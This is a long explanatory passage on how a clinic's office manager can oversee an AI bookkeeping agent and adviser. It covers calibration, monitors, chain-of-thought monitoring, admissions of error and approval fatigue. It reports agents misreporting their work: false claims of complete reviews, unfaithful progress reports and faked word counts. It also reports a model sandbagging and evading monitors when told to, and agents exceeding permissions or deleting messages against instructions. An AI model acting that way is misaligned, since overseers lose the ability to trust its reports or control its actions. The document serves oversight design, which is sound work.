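After the checks, the clinic may show the office manager the adviser's view and let her revise her decision, so that she can act on any fault the adviser found and she missed. However, she may then abandon a correct judgment. Recording her first judgment doesn't remove that risk. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, everyone recorded a judgment before seeing the model's answer, and they still moved towards that answer when it was wrong. If she and the adviser disagree about a large payment, the clinic can ask the accountant to decide instead of leaving her to defer to the adviser.

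She then decides and writes a reason. Having to write one makes it harder to click through without checking, and it gives a reviewer something to examine. Typing it takes her a minute, and after a few hundred payments she may write only "checked, fine". To slow that decline, the form can ask for one fact and the document where she found it, and only for payments above a certain amount.

Writing a reason isn't enough by itself. In the second wave of the same experiment, every participant had to explain how they reached their answer, and their research still left them more confident in the model's wrong answers. The wave had no comparison group without written reasons, so the requirement may have helped a little.

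### Matching the help to the person

The office manager needs far more help to judge a tax rate than to judge whether a delivery arrived. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, propose that an AI system should vary its help accordingly. A profile lists the subjects in which the user can judge AI output reliably, partly or hardly at all. The system answers plainly in subjects the user can judge reliably, adds warnings about its uncertainty and the user's limits in those the user can hardly judge, and decides case by case in the rest.

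They argue that forcing steps depend on people noticing when they lack expertise, and that professionals often don't notice this in fields close to their own. An office manager who has negotiated supply contracts for years might feel confident about the scanner lease, even though judging its effect on the accounts takes different expertise.

Yang and Ma tested the idea on four language models, without human participants. They gave the models exam questions with two invented profiles, one for a specialist in language technology and one for a literature professor, and counted how often the models added a warning. With the specialist's profile, warnings appeared on 1 of 30 computing questions and 27 of 30 humanities questions. With the professor's profile, they appeared on all 30 computing questions and none of the humanities questions.

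This shows that the models could follow the profile, as instructed. Yang and Ma say they did not measure whether warnings make anyone check more carefully. Some results are also worrying. Medicine and law were weak subjects in both profiles, yet the models warned the specialist on 30 of 30 questions and the professor on only 22 of 30. In econometrics, which the specialist could only partly judge, the models warned on 1 question in 30. Yang and Ma take such differences between partly familiar subjects as a sign that the models responded to the content of each question. But the specialist's profile listed econometrics as risky because technical training doesn't reliably carry over to it, so the missing warnings could equally be a failure.

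The clinic can apply the idea without relying on warnings by changing what it asks the office manager to do. She could judge alone whether goods and visitors arrived, follow a list of checks for contracts and prices, and send tax questions to the accountant. The accountant should base this profile of the manager's abilities on her past decisions, since she may not know her own limits. The profile should also be revised, because people learn with practice and can lose skills they stop using.

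### How the office manager finds a duplicate

Suppose the bookkeeping agent proposes to pay the laundry firm's 486-euro bill for April. The office manager sees only the invoice. She remembers the van coming every week, so she enters "pay" and puts her confidence at 90%.

The adviser now takes her through the accountant's list. It asks what the clinic received for this money and where that is recorded. She answers that the firm collected linen four times, opens the folder of slips and types in their numbers. The adviser then asks, "Which earlier payments to this firm cover any of the same slips?" without suggesting whether there are any.

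She sorts the payment list by supplier and finds a payment of 486 euros on 6 May. It could have been for March, so she opens the invoice for that payment. The layout and the invoice number are different, but the four slip numbers are the same. "We've already paid this," she writes. The adviser asks what would have to be true for both invoices to be correct. She replies that the firm would have had to collect eight times, and there are only four slips for April.

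She changes her decision to "hold" and writes why: "Same four slips as the invoice paid on 6 May. Will phone the firm." The screen then reveals the verdict that the adviser had saved at the start, "safe to approve". The adviser had missed the duplicate because it searched for earlier payments by invoice number, and the firm had reissued April's bill under a new number after changing its billing software. The conversation took about five minutes and saved 486 euros. The office manager could catch a fault that both AI systems had missed because the questions didn't require either system to have found signs of it.

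### The same invoice with leading questions

Now suppose the adviser writes its own questions after reaching its verdict. It says, "This looks like the regular laundry bill for April. The firm came every week, didn't it?" The office manager says yes. The adviser asks whether 486 euros is the usual monthly charge. She checks the March bill and confirms that it is. The adviser then says it found no earlier payment under this invoice number and asks her to confirm that. She searches for the number and finds nothing. The adviser then asks, "Then is there any reason not to pay?"

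She can't think of one. She raises her confidence to 99%, approves the payment and writes "Weekly collections, usual amount, not paid before." Yet all three answers would have been the same for a duplicate under a new number, so the odds against that fault are still nine to one, as they were before she started.

The record looks diligent, with a first judgment, three checks with true answers, two searches and a written reason. A reviewer could start with the written reason, because it goes beyond what the overseer checked. The overseer confirmed that the clinic had paid nothing under this invoice number, but she wrote that it had not paid the bill before. The reviewer could then ask whether each answer in the conversation would have changed if the invoice had been a duplicate or a bill for work that nobody did. If none would have changed, the conversation could not have revealed either problem.

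The wording can also show that a question is leading. Ending with "didn't it?" suggests the answer, and so does opening with a remark that the bill looks regular. Subtler hints are easier to find across many conversations. The reviewer could show only the adviser's questions to someone who hasn't seen the invoices and ask them to guess the adviser's verdict. If they guess right much more often than they would without the questions, the questions reveal the verdict. With access to the adviser's settings, the reviewer could also replace its saved verdict with the opposite one and run it again on the same invoice. Leading questions would probably change to favor the new verdict, while questions from a fixed list would stay the same.

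Results alone can hide the problem, because leading questions sometimes produce the right decision. If the adviser had asked, "Isn't this the bill you paid on 6 May?", the office manager would probably have held the payment. The clinic would have kept its 486 euros, but a reviewer couldn't count the case as evidence that the manager would find a duplicate the adviser had missed.

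## Reporting confidence, doubt and status

Checking the laundry bill took the office manager five minutes. At that rate, 1,000 payments a year would take her more than 80 hours, so she needs some indication of which ones to check. *State signals*, reports on the condition of the adviser or the overseen system, can provide it. The clinic's screen might show how confident the adviser is, what it did not check, what the bookkeeping agent has done and may do, alarms from automatic monitors, and a system's own report that it made an error. Some of these signals come from records that software keeps, while others are only a model's account of itself and are often wrong. Merging them all into one coloured light beside each payment would hide that difference.

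### What a confidence figure means

If an adviser is well *calibrated*, nine in ten of the verdicts it marks 90% are right. The Brier score measures how far an adviser falls short of being both certain and right:

*Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose three advisers judge the same ten payments and each gets eight right.

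| Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% on all ten | 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² ≈ 0.18 |
| 80% on all ten | 0.8 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 0.16 |
| 95% on six, all right; 50% on four, two of them right | 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.50² ≈ 0.10 |

The adviser that gives 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help the office manager choose which payments to check. The one that drops to 50% on four payments points her to those four, which include both mistakes. An adviser also can't expect to improve its Brier score by exaggerating or understating its confidence, which makes that score a better target than most.

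ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models this way on 200 four-option questions. A quarter of the questions were unanswerable without special knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. The two best models scored 0.103, but five did worse than honest guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models at the time. Some of the models that did worse than guessing were reasonably accurate, so the clinic can't infer good calibration from a good record, and it has to measure again whenever the vendor changes the model.

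Measuring the error rate takes many payments with known answers. If the accountant finds no mistakes in 100 payments marked 99%, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. She would have to review about 300 without finding a mistake to rule out an error rate above 1% with the usual 95% certainty.

Confidence figures also tend to be most inflated where the overseer most needs help. Moore's *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates were best calibrated when the researchers asked the agents to look for bugs instead of making an ordinary assessment. The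 clinic could try having the adviser look for faults in a payment before it gives a confidence figure.

### Asking for confidence or running the adviser again

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the adviser for one. The clinic can also run the adviser several times on the same payment and count how often it reaches the same verdict, as the Google DeepMind team did with its fact-checker. This method worked fairly well for checking facts, but no confidence score worked on Xu and colleagues' deception questions.

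Agreement among a model's answers is misleading when the model keeps making the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computing course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. The full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those. A smaller version gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate.

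GPT-4.1 is now an old model and the questions were very hard, so the clinic shouldn't expect half of its adviser's consistent verdicts to be wrong. But a search by invoice number would miss the reissued laundry bill every time, even if repeated 50 times. In an exploratory check, Ding also found that some OpenAI and Anthropic models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Agreement between the clinic's adviser and its bookkeeping agent is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions, even though the two run on different models.

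Asking a model how confident it is and counting how often its repeated answers agree work better together than either does alone. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods using three mid-sized open models and 17 sets of questions. The table gives the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Random scores would give 50%.

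| Source of the score | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities, law and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 71.3% | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Stated confidence, eight runs | 81.4% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Agreement, eight runs | 79.4% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Both, two runs | 84.2% | 80.2% | 74.9% |

Two runs with both signals did better than eight runs with either signal alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that rewording the request doesn't consistently remove overconfidence, while adding repeated runs can help. However, two runs with both signals scored 84.3% on business questions but only 65.4% on law questions, and a scanner lease involves both subjects.

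Del and colleagues combined the signals by giving them equal weight:

*combined score = ½ × share of runs that agree + ½ × average stated confidence of those runs*

If two runs both approve a payment, with confidence of 90% and 80%, the score is 0.925. If the runs disagree, even a confidence of 90% gives only 0.70. The clinic can use these scores to rank payments, but a score of 0.925 doesn't mean that 92.5% of such verdicts are right. Before turning the scores into percentages, the clinic should compare them with the accountant's findings.

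### How laypeople read doubt

A good confidence score helps the office manager only if she interprets it correctly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge how likely answers from three models were to be right. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time.

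Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell which were right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly found that explanations shown after an AI's answer raised people's confidence but made them no more accurate than the answer alone had.

Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve. The team simulated the matching by selecting responses afterwards, so nobody used such a system. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. So if the adviser is unsure how to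 book the leased scanner, telling the office manager is useful only if she can pass the question to the accountant.

An AI's expressions of doubt can help more when people can look things up. In a 2023 experiment, 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Some also saw answers from an AI that was right half the time. Those who saw the AI's answers were right 63.9% of the time when it expressed no doubt, and 72.8% when half of its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". People without the AI were right 74.2% of the time.

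The researchers had attached the doubtful phrases at random, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped because the AI was so unreliable that any prompt to check was worthwhile. People reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with these phrases and 23% of the others. With an adviser that is usually right, the same phrases would mostly waste time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) also describes a study in which hedging made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but did not improve accuracy.

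Words for doubt are also imprecise. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people sensibly relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. But they relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time, a difference few writers would intend. The clinic should choose a few fixed phrases and attach an instruction to each.

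Numbers are more precise, but people may hardly react to them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers.

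People can learn to correct for bias in an AI's stated confidence if they soon find out when the AI was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people guess from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them the result each time. Over 50 rounds, people with an overconfident AI improved from 55% to 87% correct. Reversed confidence, where a high figure meant that the AI was probably wrong, was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people given it failed to learn it.

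The office manager has far fewer mistakes to learn from than the people in that experiment. Their AI was wrong half the time, so they saw about 25 mistakes in 50 rounds. An adviser that is right 98% of the time would make about one mistake in 50 payments, and the accountant might not find it until the end of the year. The clinic therefore has to correct the confidence figure for her. Since showing a confidence figure with a verdict misled people in the fact-checking study, the clinic may do better to hide the figure from her and use it to decide which payments she needs to check.

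### What the adviser did not check

The better of the two messages about the steriliser noted that the search had not covered the visitors' log. An adviser can list such gaps itself, or software can compile the list by comparing the files the adviser should have opened with those it did open.

The adviser's own account of its work is a poor source. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model could process all the files at once, and the instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The test was lenient, since a single line found only in a given file was enough to count that file as opened.

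Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the reader. About 53% falsely claimed to be complete, and another 28% did not mention the gap. The published counts were 366 complete reviews and 409 false claims of completeness, so even if every complete review said it was complete, fewer than half of all such claims would have been true. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

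Another AI model classified the reports, so the split between false claims and silence may be slightly off. The record of opened files came directly from logs, and the clinic can use the same kind. Its software could show "Opened 14 of 17 files. Not opened: cleaning contract, two delivery notes", and the office manager could open those three herself or hold the payment.

Such a list has limits, because an agent can open a file and read only part of it, and the software can list only the files it knows about. The paper visitors' log should therefore appear as unchecked on every bill for work done on the premises.

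### What the agent has done and may do

Agents also misreport their progress. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between programmers and coding agents, and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. It also studied claims that agents had taken back after a user challenged them, and 69.3% of those overstated success.

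In one case, a user reported that a database was missing some tables. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out. A list of the agent's actions would have looked fine, since it had changed the code, and only the restart showed that the repair had failed. Resolving problems like this took users 4.3 further messages on average.

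Bookkeeping agents may be more or less reliable than coding agents, but either way the clinic can protect itself by taking each status from the system that records it. The bank confirms whether a payment has gone out, and the ledger shows whether the totals match. The screen should keep "proposed", "released", "sent" and "confirmed by the bank" separate, since an agent might describe any of them as "done". It should also take the agent's permissions from the bank's and the accounting software's settings, because an agent can be wrong about those too. If the settings show that the agent can now change suppliers' bank details and the office manager doesn't know why, she should stop the agent and ask whoever manages the settings.

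Where no outside system can confirm a claim, a second AI system can compare it with the agent's log. Yang and colleagues built a checker that looks for the kinds of false claim they had found. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missing false claims and flagging true ones, about 13 points more than the same model scored when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It still made mistakes, so the clinic would have to treat its findings as warnings to investigate.

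### What an alarm means, and what silence means

An automatic monitor examines each of the agent's actions and raises an alarm if something matches a rule or looks suspicious to another AI model. Suppose 1% of actions are harmful, and the monitor raises an alarm on 90% of those and on 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, the result would be:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
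| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. Of the 9,415 silent actions, 10 are harmful, or about 0.1%. In general, if *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions that raise an alarm, and *f* the share of harmless actions that do:

*share of alarms that are real = hc ÷ (hc + (1 − h)f)*

*share of silent actions that are harmful = h(1 − c) ÷ (h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 − f))*

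An overseer who hears that the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions may assume that an alarm is 90% likely to be real, and accuse a supplier of fraud. She may also become too dismissive. Six alarms in a row will all be false more than a third of the time, and she may then ignore the seventh. That would be a mistake, because an alarm raises the chance of harm from 1% to 15%, which easily justifies a phone call before a large payment goes out. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how common harm is. Fewer than 2% of alarms are real if one action in 1,000 is harmful, compared with about half if one in 20 is.

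Silence is easier to misread, because a 0.1% risk sounds safe. Silence does lower the risk, but the monitor still missed a tenth of the harmful actions, and the 0.1% figure holds only if the monitor is running and the harmful actions resemble those in its tests. If the monitor has crashed, the risk is still 1%. If a fraudster has designed invoices so that the monitor catches only half of them, about 0.5% of the actions it doesn't flag are harmful. A monitor that compares bank details also won't flag a bill that has the correct details but charges for work nobody did.

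The screen must therefore not present the absence of an alarm as approval. The office manager would take a green tick to mean that the payment had been judged sound, when the monitor had only checked for certain faults and found none. A plain grey line reading "No alarm. Monitor compared bank details and invoice numbers at 10:42" would be more accurate. If the monitor hasn't run, the screen should show that and keep the payment on hold.

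A fall in the number of alarms is ambiguous for the same reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment and reports other tests that support it. But the number of real alarms depends on *h* × *c*, so it would also halve if the model misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught half as much. This possibility needs ruling out because OpenAI reports on the same page that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

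### Written reasoning as a warning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can search this reasoning for signs of trouble. If the bookkeeping agent writes "No order exists for this invoice, so I will create one", the clinic can stop the payment before the false order makes it look legitimate.

This works only if the model writes down what it is about to do. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well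 monitors can use its reasoning. Forkast, a news site, reports that a measure of the model's control over its reasoning rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do when told to evade more than how it behaves in ordinary work. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Still, a monitor that relies on incriminating sentences becomes less useful as models write fewer of them.

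The clinic should therefore treat a worrying sentence in the AI's reasoning as a reason to hold a payment, but it shouldn't treat clean reasoning as a reason to approve one. The office manager shouldn't have to read the reasoning herself, since laypeople are bad at working out which parts of it led to the answer. An automatic monitor can instead quote the worrying sentence and name the payment it concerns.

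### Admissions of error

A system may also report its own mistakes. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a report after its answer. The report lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. During training, a separate model rewards the report only for honesty. An admission never lowers the reward for the original answer, even if the model earned that reward by misbehaving.

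In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, which made the letter look correct, but the counts were wrong. The second report acknowledged that the letter did not follow the instruction.

OpenAI reports a 4.4% chance that the model breaks an instruction and doesn't admit it, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is a share of all test cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If a model broke instructions in 10% of cases, 4.4% would mean that it failed to admit 44% of its violations. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. Confessions at that rate are useful, but many violations could still go unadmitted.

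According to OpenAI, almost all of the missing admissions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. This suggests that the model rarely hid mistakes deliberately, but the clinic still can't rely on its adviser to report every mistake. When the adviser searched for the laundry bill by invoice number, it had no sign that it had missed a duplicate, so it would have had nothing to admit. OpenAI also describes the method as a proof of concept, and the clinic can't assume that its adviser has had this training.

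An apology in conversation is even weaker evidence. If the office manager tells the adviser that it missed something, it may agree simply because she said so. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that coding agents had retracted after being challenged, and for 56 of them the records did not show what state the work had been in. She should treat an admission as a reason to check for the fault. If the fault is real, she should also hold similar payments, because the same method may have failed on all of them.

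### What to do on seeing each signal

The responses below assume that the office manager can hold a payment at little cost, open the clinic's records and ask the accountant.

| Signal | What it means | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The verdict is more likely to be wrong, if past results support the score | Check the parts she can judge and send the rest to the accountant |
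| High confidence | The adviser has usually been right on such cases, if past results support the score | Carry out the usual checks |
| Files or facts not checked | Nobody has looked there yet | Look there herself, or hold the payment |
| The adviser reports a complete review | A claim that is often false | Compare it with the software's list of opened files |
| The agent reports that it has finished | The agent's own account of its work | Look for confirmation from the bank or the ledger |
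| Unexpected permission | The agent can do more than she thought | Stop the agent and ask who changed the setting |
| Alarm | Harm is much more likely than usual, though most alarms may be false | Hold the payment and check the fault that the alarm names |
| No alarm | The monitor did not find the faults it looks for | Carry out the usual checks |
| Monitor not running | Nothing has looked for those faults | Hold payments until it runs again |
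| Worrying sentence in the written reasoning | The agent may be planning or hiding something | Hold the payment and ask for a review of the agent's log |
| Nothing worrying in the written reasoning | Little, since a model can leave things out | Carry out the usual checks |
| Admission of error | A possible fault, and perhaps a faulty method | Check the fault, and if it is real, hold similar payments |
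| No admission of error | The system may not have recognised its mistake | Carry out the usual checks |

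## Advising on approvals while an agent is working

The bookkeeping agent can ask for permission while it works, such as before it opens a file, edits a supplier's record or sends an email, as well as when it has a payment ready. If each payment took 12 such steps and the clinic made 20 payments a week, an agent that asked every time would send the office manager 240 requests a week. Reviewing them would take 20 hours at five minutes each, or 20 minutes at five seconds each. An office manager who also has to run the front desk will spend only five seconds on each request, especially if the requests use technical language.

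### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes it among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, who approved 93% of the agent's requests. Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

Careful reviewers can still have a high approval rate. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person approves 97% of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command, though plans may also need correcting more often.

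According to Anthropic, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In another 31, the agent had asked, but the request showed only the command, not its effect. One such command, `python3 setup.py`, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

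Time pressure adds to the problem. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Approving can also become a habit over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. Some of the increase may reflect trust the agents had earned, but the effort reviewers put into their comments suggested that habit explained more of it.

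### What experienced users do

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises Anthropic's usage data from February 2026. Programmers new to Claude Code let it run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

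Anthropic thinks experienced users keep supervising but change their strategy. A beginner who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the same figures would appear if experienced users watched less and reacted only when something visibly broke. The 17% of interruptions that occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much had little to do with catching faults. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up earlier. Neither figure measures how many harmful steps went through.

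The strategy would work less well for the office manager than for a programmer. A broken program often produces an error message, but a payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment until the supplier complains.

### Losing track of the agent

A person can read every request and still not know what the agent is doing overall. Researchers call this knowledge *situation awareness*. It involves noticing what is going on and understanding what it means.

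*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports on people supervising agents that operated websites with dark patterns, designs that trick users into choices they don't intend. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised an agent. They often avoided it by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, which is safe but leaves the work undone. The screen showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

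One agent in that study asked for confirmation before placing an order, but chose between several valid options without consulting the user. The clinic could have the same problem, because the bookkeeping agent decides which delivery note matches a bill before it asks to pay the bill, and its request may not mention that choice.

Showing people everything doesn't solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small errors with large effects when the display listed the agent's steps with summaries between them.

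People are much better at noticing obvious failures than hidden ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes its code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews, one person recalled that an AI's reference to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it", but a duplicate laundry bill wouldn't alert the office manager in the same way.

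### How often people stop a harmful action

Two studies from August 2026 give rates. In the first, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

The second study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another had an AI model review each action. The third set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

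| Arrangement | Harmful or unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: person approves each command | 13.6% |
| The same, early in a session | about 17% |
| The same, after 50 or more requests | about 5% |
| Anthropic: automatic check of the same commands | 89% |
| Yan: person approves each action | about 60% |
| Yan: AI model reviews each action | about 54% |
| Yan: person sets rules in advance | about 40% |

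The last three figures follow from Yan's published counts and differences. The 35 people who set rules faced 245 unrequested actions between them and let 148 through. The other two arrangements stopped a larger share of such actions, by 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points.

People did far better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's experiment, probably in part because more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command among many routine ones, and they had no project of their own to protect. Serious faults are rare at the clinic, as they were in Anthropic's experiment, but the office manager can understand most of what is at stake, as people could in Yan's study, so neither study's rate predicts how well she would do.

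The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's data is consistent with approval fatigue. But testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, so part of the decline could reflect which testers got that far.

In the same experiment, tired testers added little to an automatic check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped six of those, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is a company's study of its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, but the gap between the check and the testers is too large to dismiss. Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several plans in August, though it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

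### Before the run: agreeing limits

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers don't only react to what an agent does. They also restrict it beforehand and plan the work with it. The adviser can help the office manager do the same by turning the week's task into a few limits in plain words:

> Pay only bills that match an order. Never pay one supplier more than 500 euros a week. Ask before changing a supplier's bank account. Never email anyone outside the clinic.

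Yan's results show how such limits can fail. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, the person approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules covered only 15. The rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once setup was included. So the adviser should press for "allow" or "never" wherever the office manager can decide in advance, and show her an example of what each rule would block. "Ask" should remain for the few actions where the answer depends on the case.

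Written limits affect how some agents behave. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report, describes a study in which researchers removed one sentence requiring the user's consent from Claude Code's instructions. The share of runs in which it went beyond the request rose from 0% to 17.1%. But agents don't always follow instructions. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. The clinic therefore needs the bank to block payments above the limit, and the accounting software to block changes to bank details that the person supervising the agent hasn't approved.

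Users can't always set such limits. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often making people either approve actions one by one or hand approvals to an AI reviewer they may have little control over.

The adviser can also misdescribe what a tool does. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by their consequences, using only their names and descriptions. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, many chosen to be difficult, it agreed with human labels on the main action 90% of the time and on the full set of actions 69% of the time. An adviser with the same weakness might describe a tool that deletes records as one that edits them. Whoever installs the clinic's software should check these descriptions once, before the office manager relies on them.

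### At a request: four facts

When the agent asks for approval, the adviser should say in plain language what the action is, what it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and what would make it wrong. The last point gives the office manager something to check, because a plain description alone may not prompt her to look for a fault. Yan's requests also described each action without recommending approval, and people who reviewed every action individually still let about 40% of the unrequested ones through.

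The third fact tells her how much care the request deserves:

*loss from a wrong approval = amount at stake × share that nobody can recover + cost of putting it right*

By the earlier figure, a needless hold costs 15 euros. If the agent enters 1,860 euros under the wrong heading and the accountant can correct that for five euros, the hold costs more than the mistake. If the risk is instead losing the same money permanently to a fraudster, a one-in-120 chance of fraud is enough to justify the hold.

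Here is a request as the bookkeeping agent's software might display it:

> Allow this action? `vendor.update(id=2041, iban="…7716", cascade=true)`
> Reason: sync vendor master with latest invoice.
> Options: Allow / Always allow / Deny

The office manager can't tell from this that money is involved. "Cascade" means that the change also applies to every unpaid bill from the supplier, and "Always allow" would let later changes of bank account through without a question. The adviser could rewrite the request like this:

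> **Action:** change the cleaning firm's bank account from the one ending 3302 to the one ending 7716.
> **What it touches:** three unpaid bills, 1,860 euros in total. All three would go to the new account.
> **Can you undo it?** Yes, until the payments go out on Friday at noon. After that, the bank may not be able to get the money back.
> **It would be wrong if** the firm has not changed its account. The new number comes from an invoice that arrived by email on Monday. The search found nothing else that confirms it.
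> **To find out:** phone the firm on the number in its contract, not the one on the invoice.
> **Options:** Hold / Change the account

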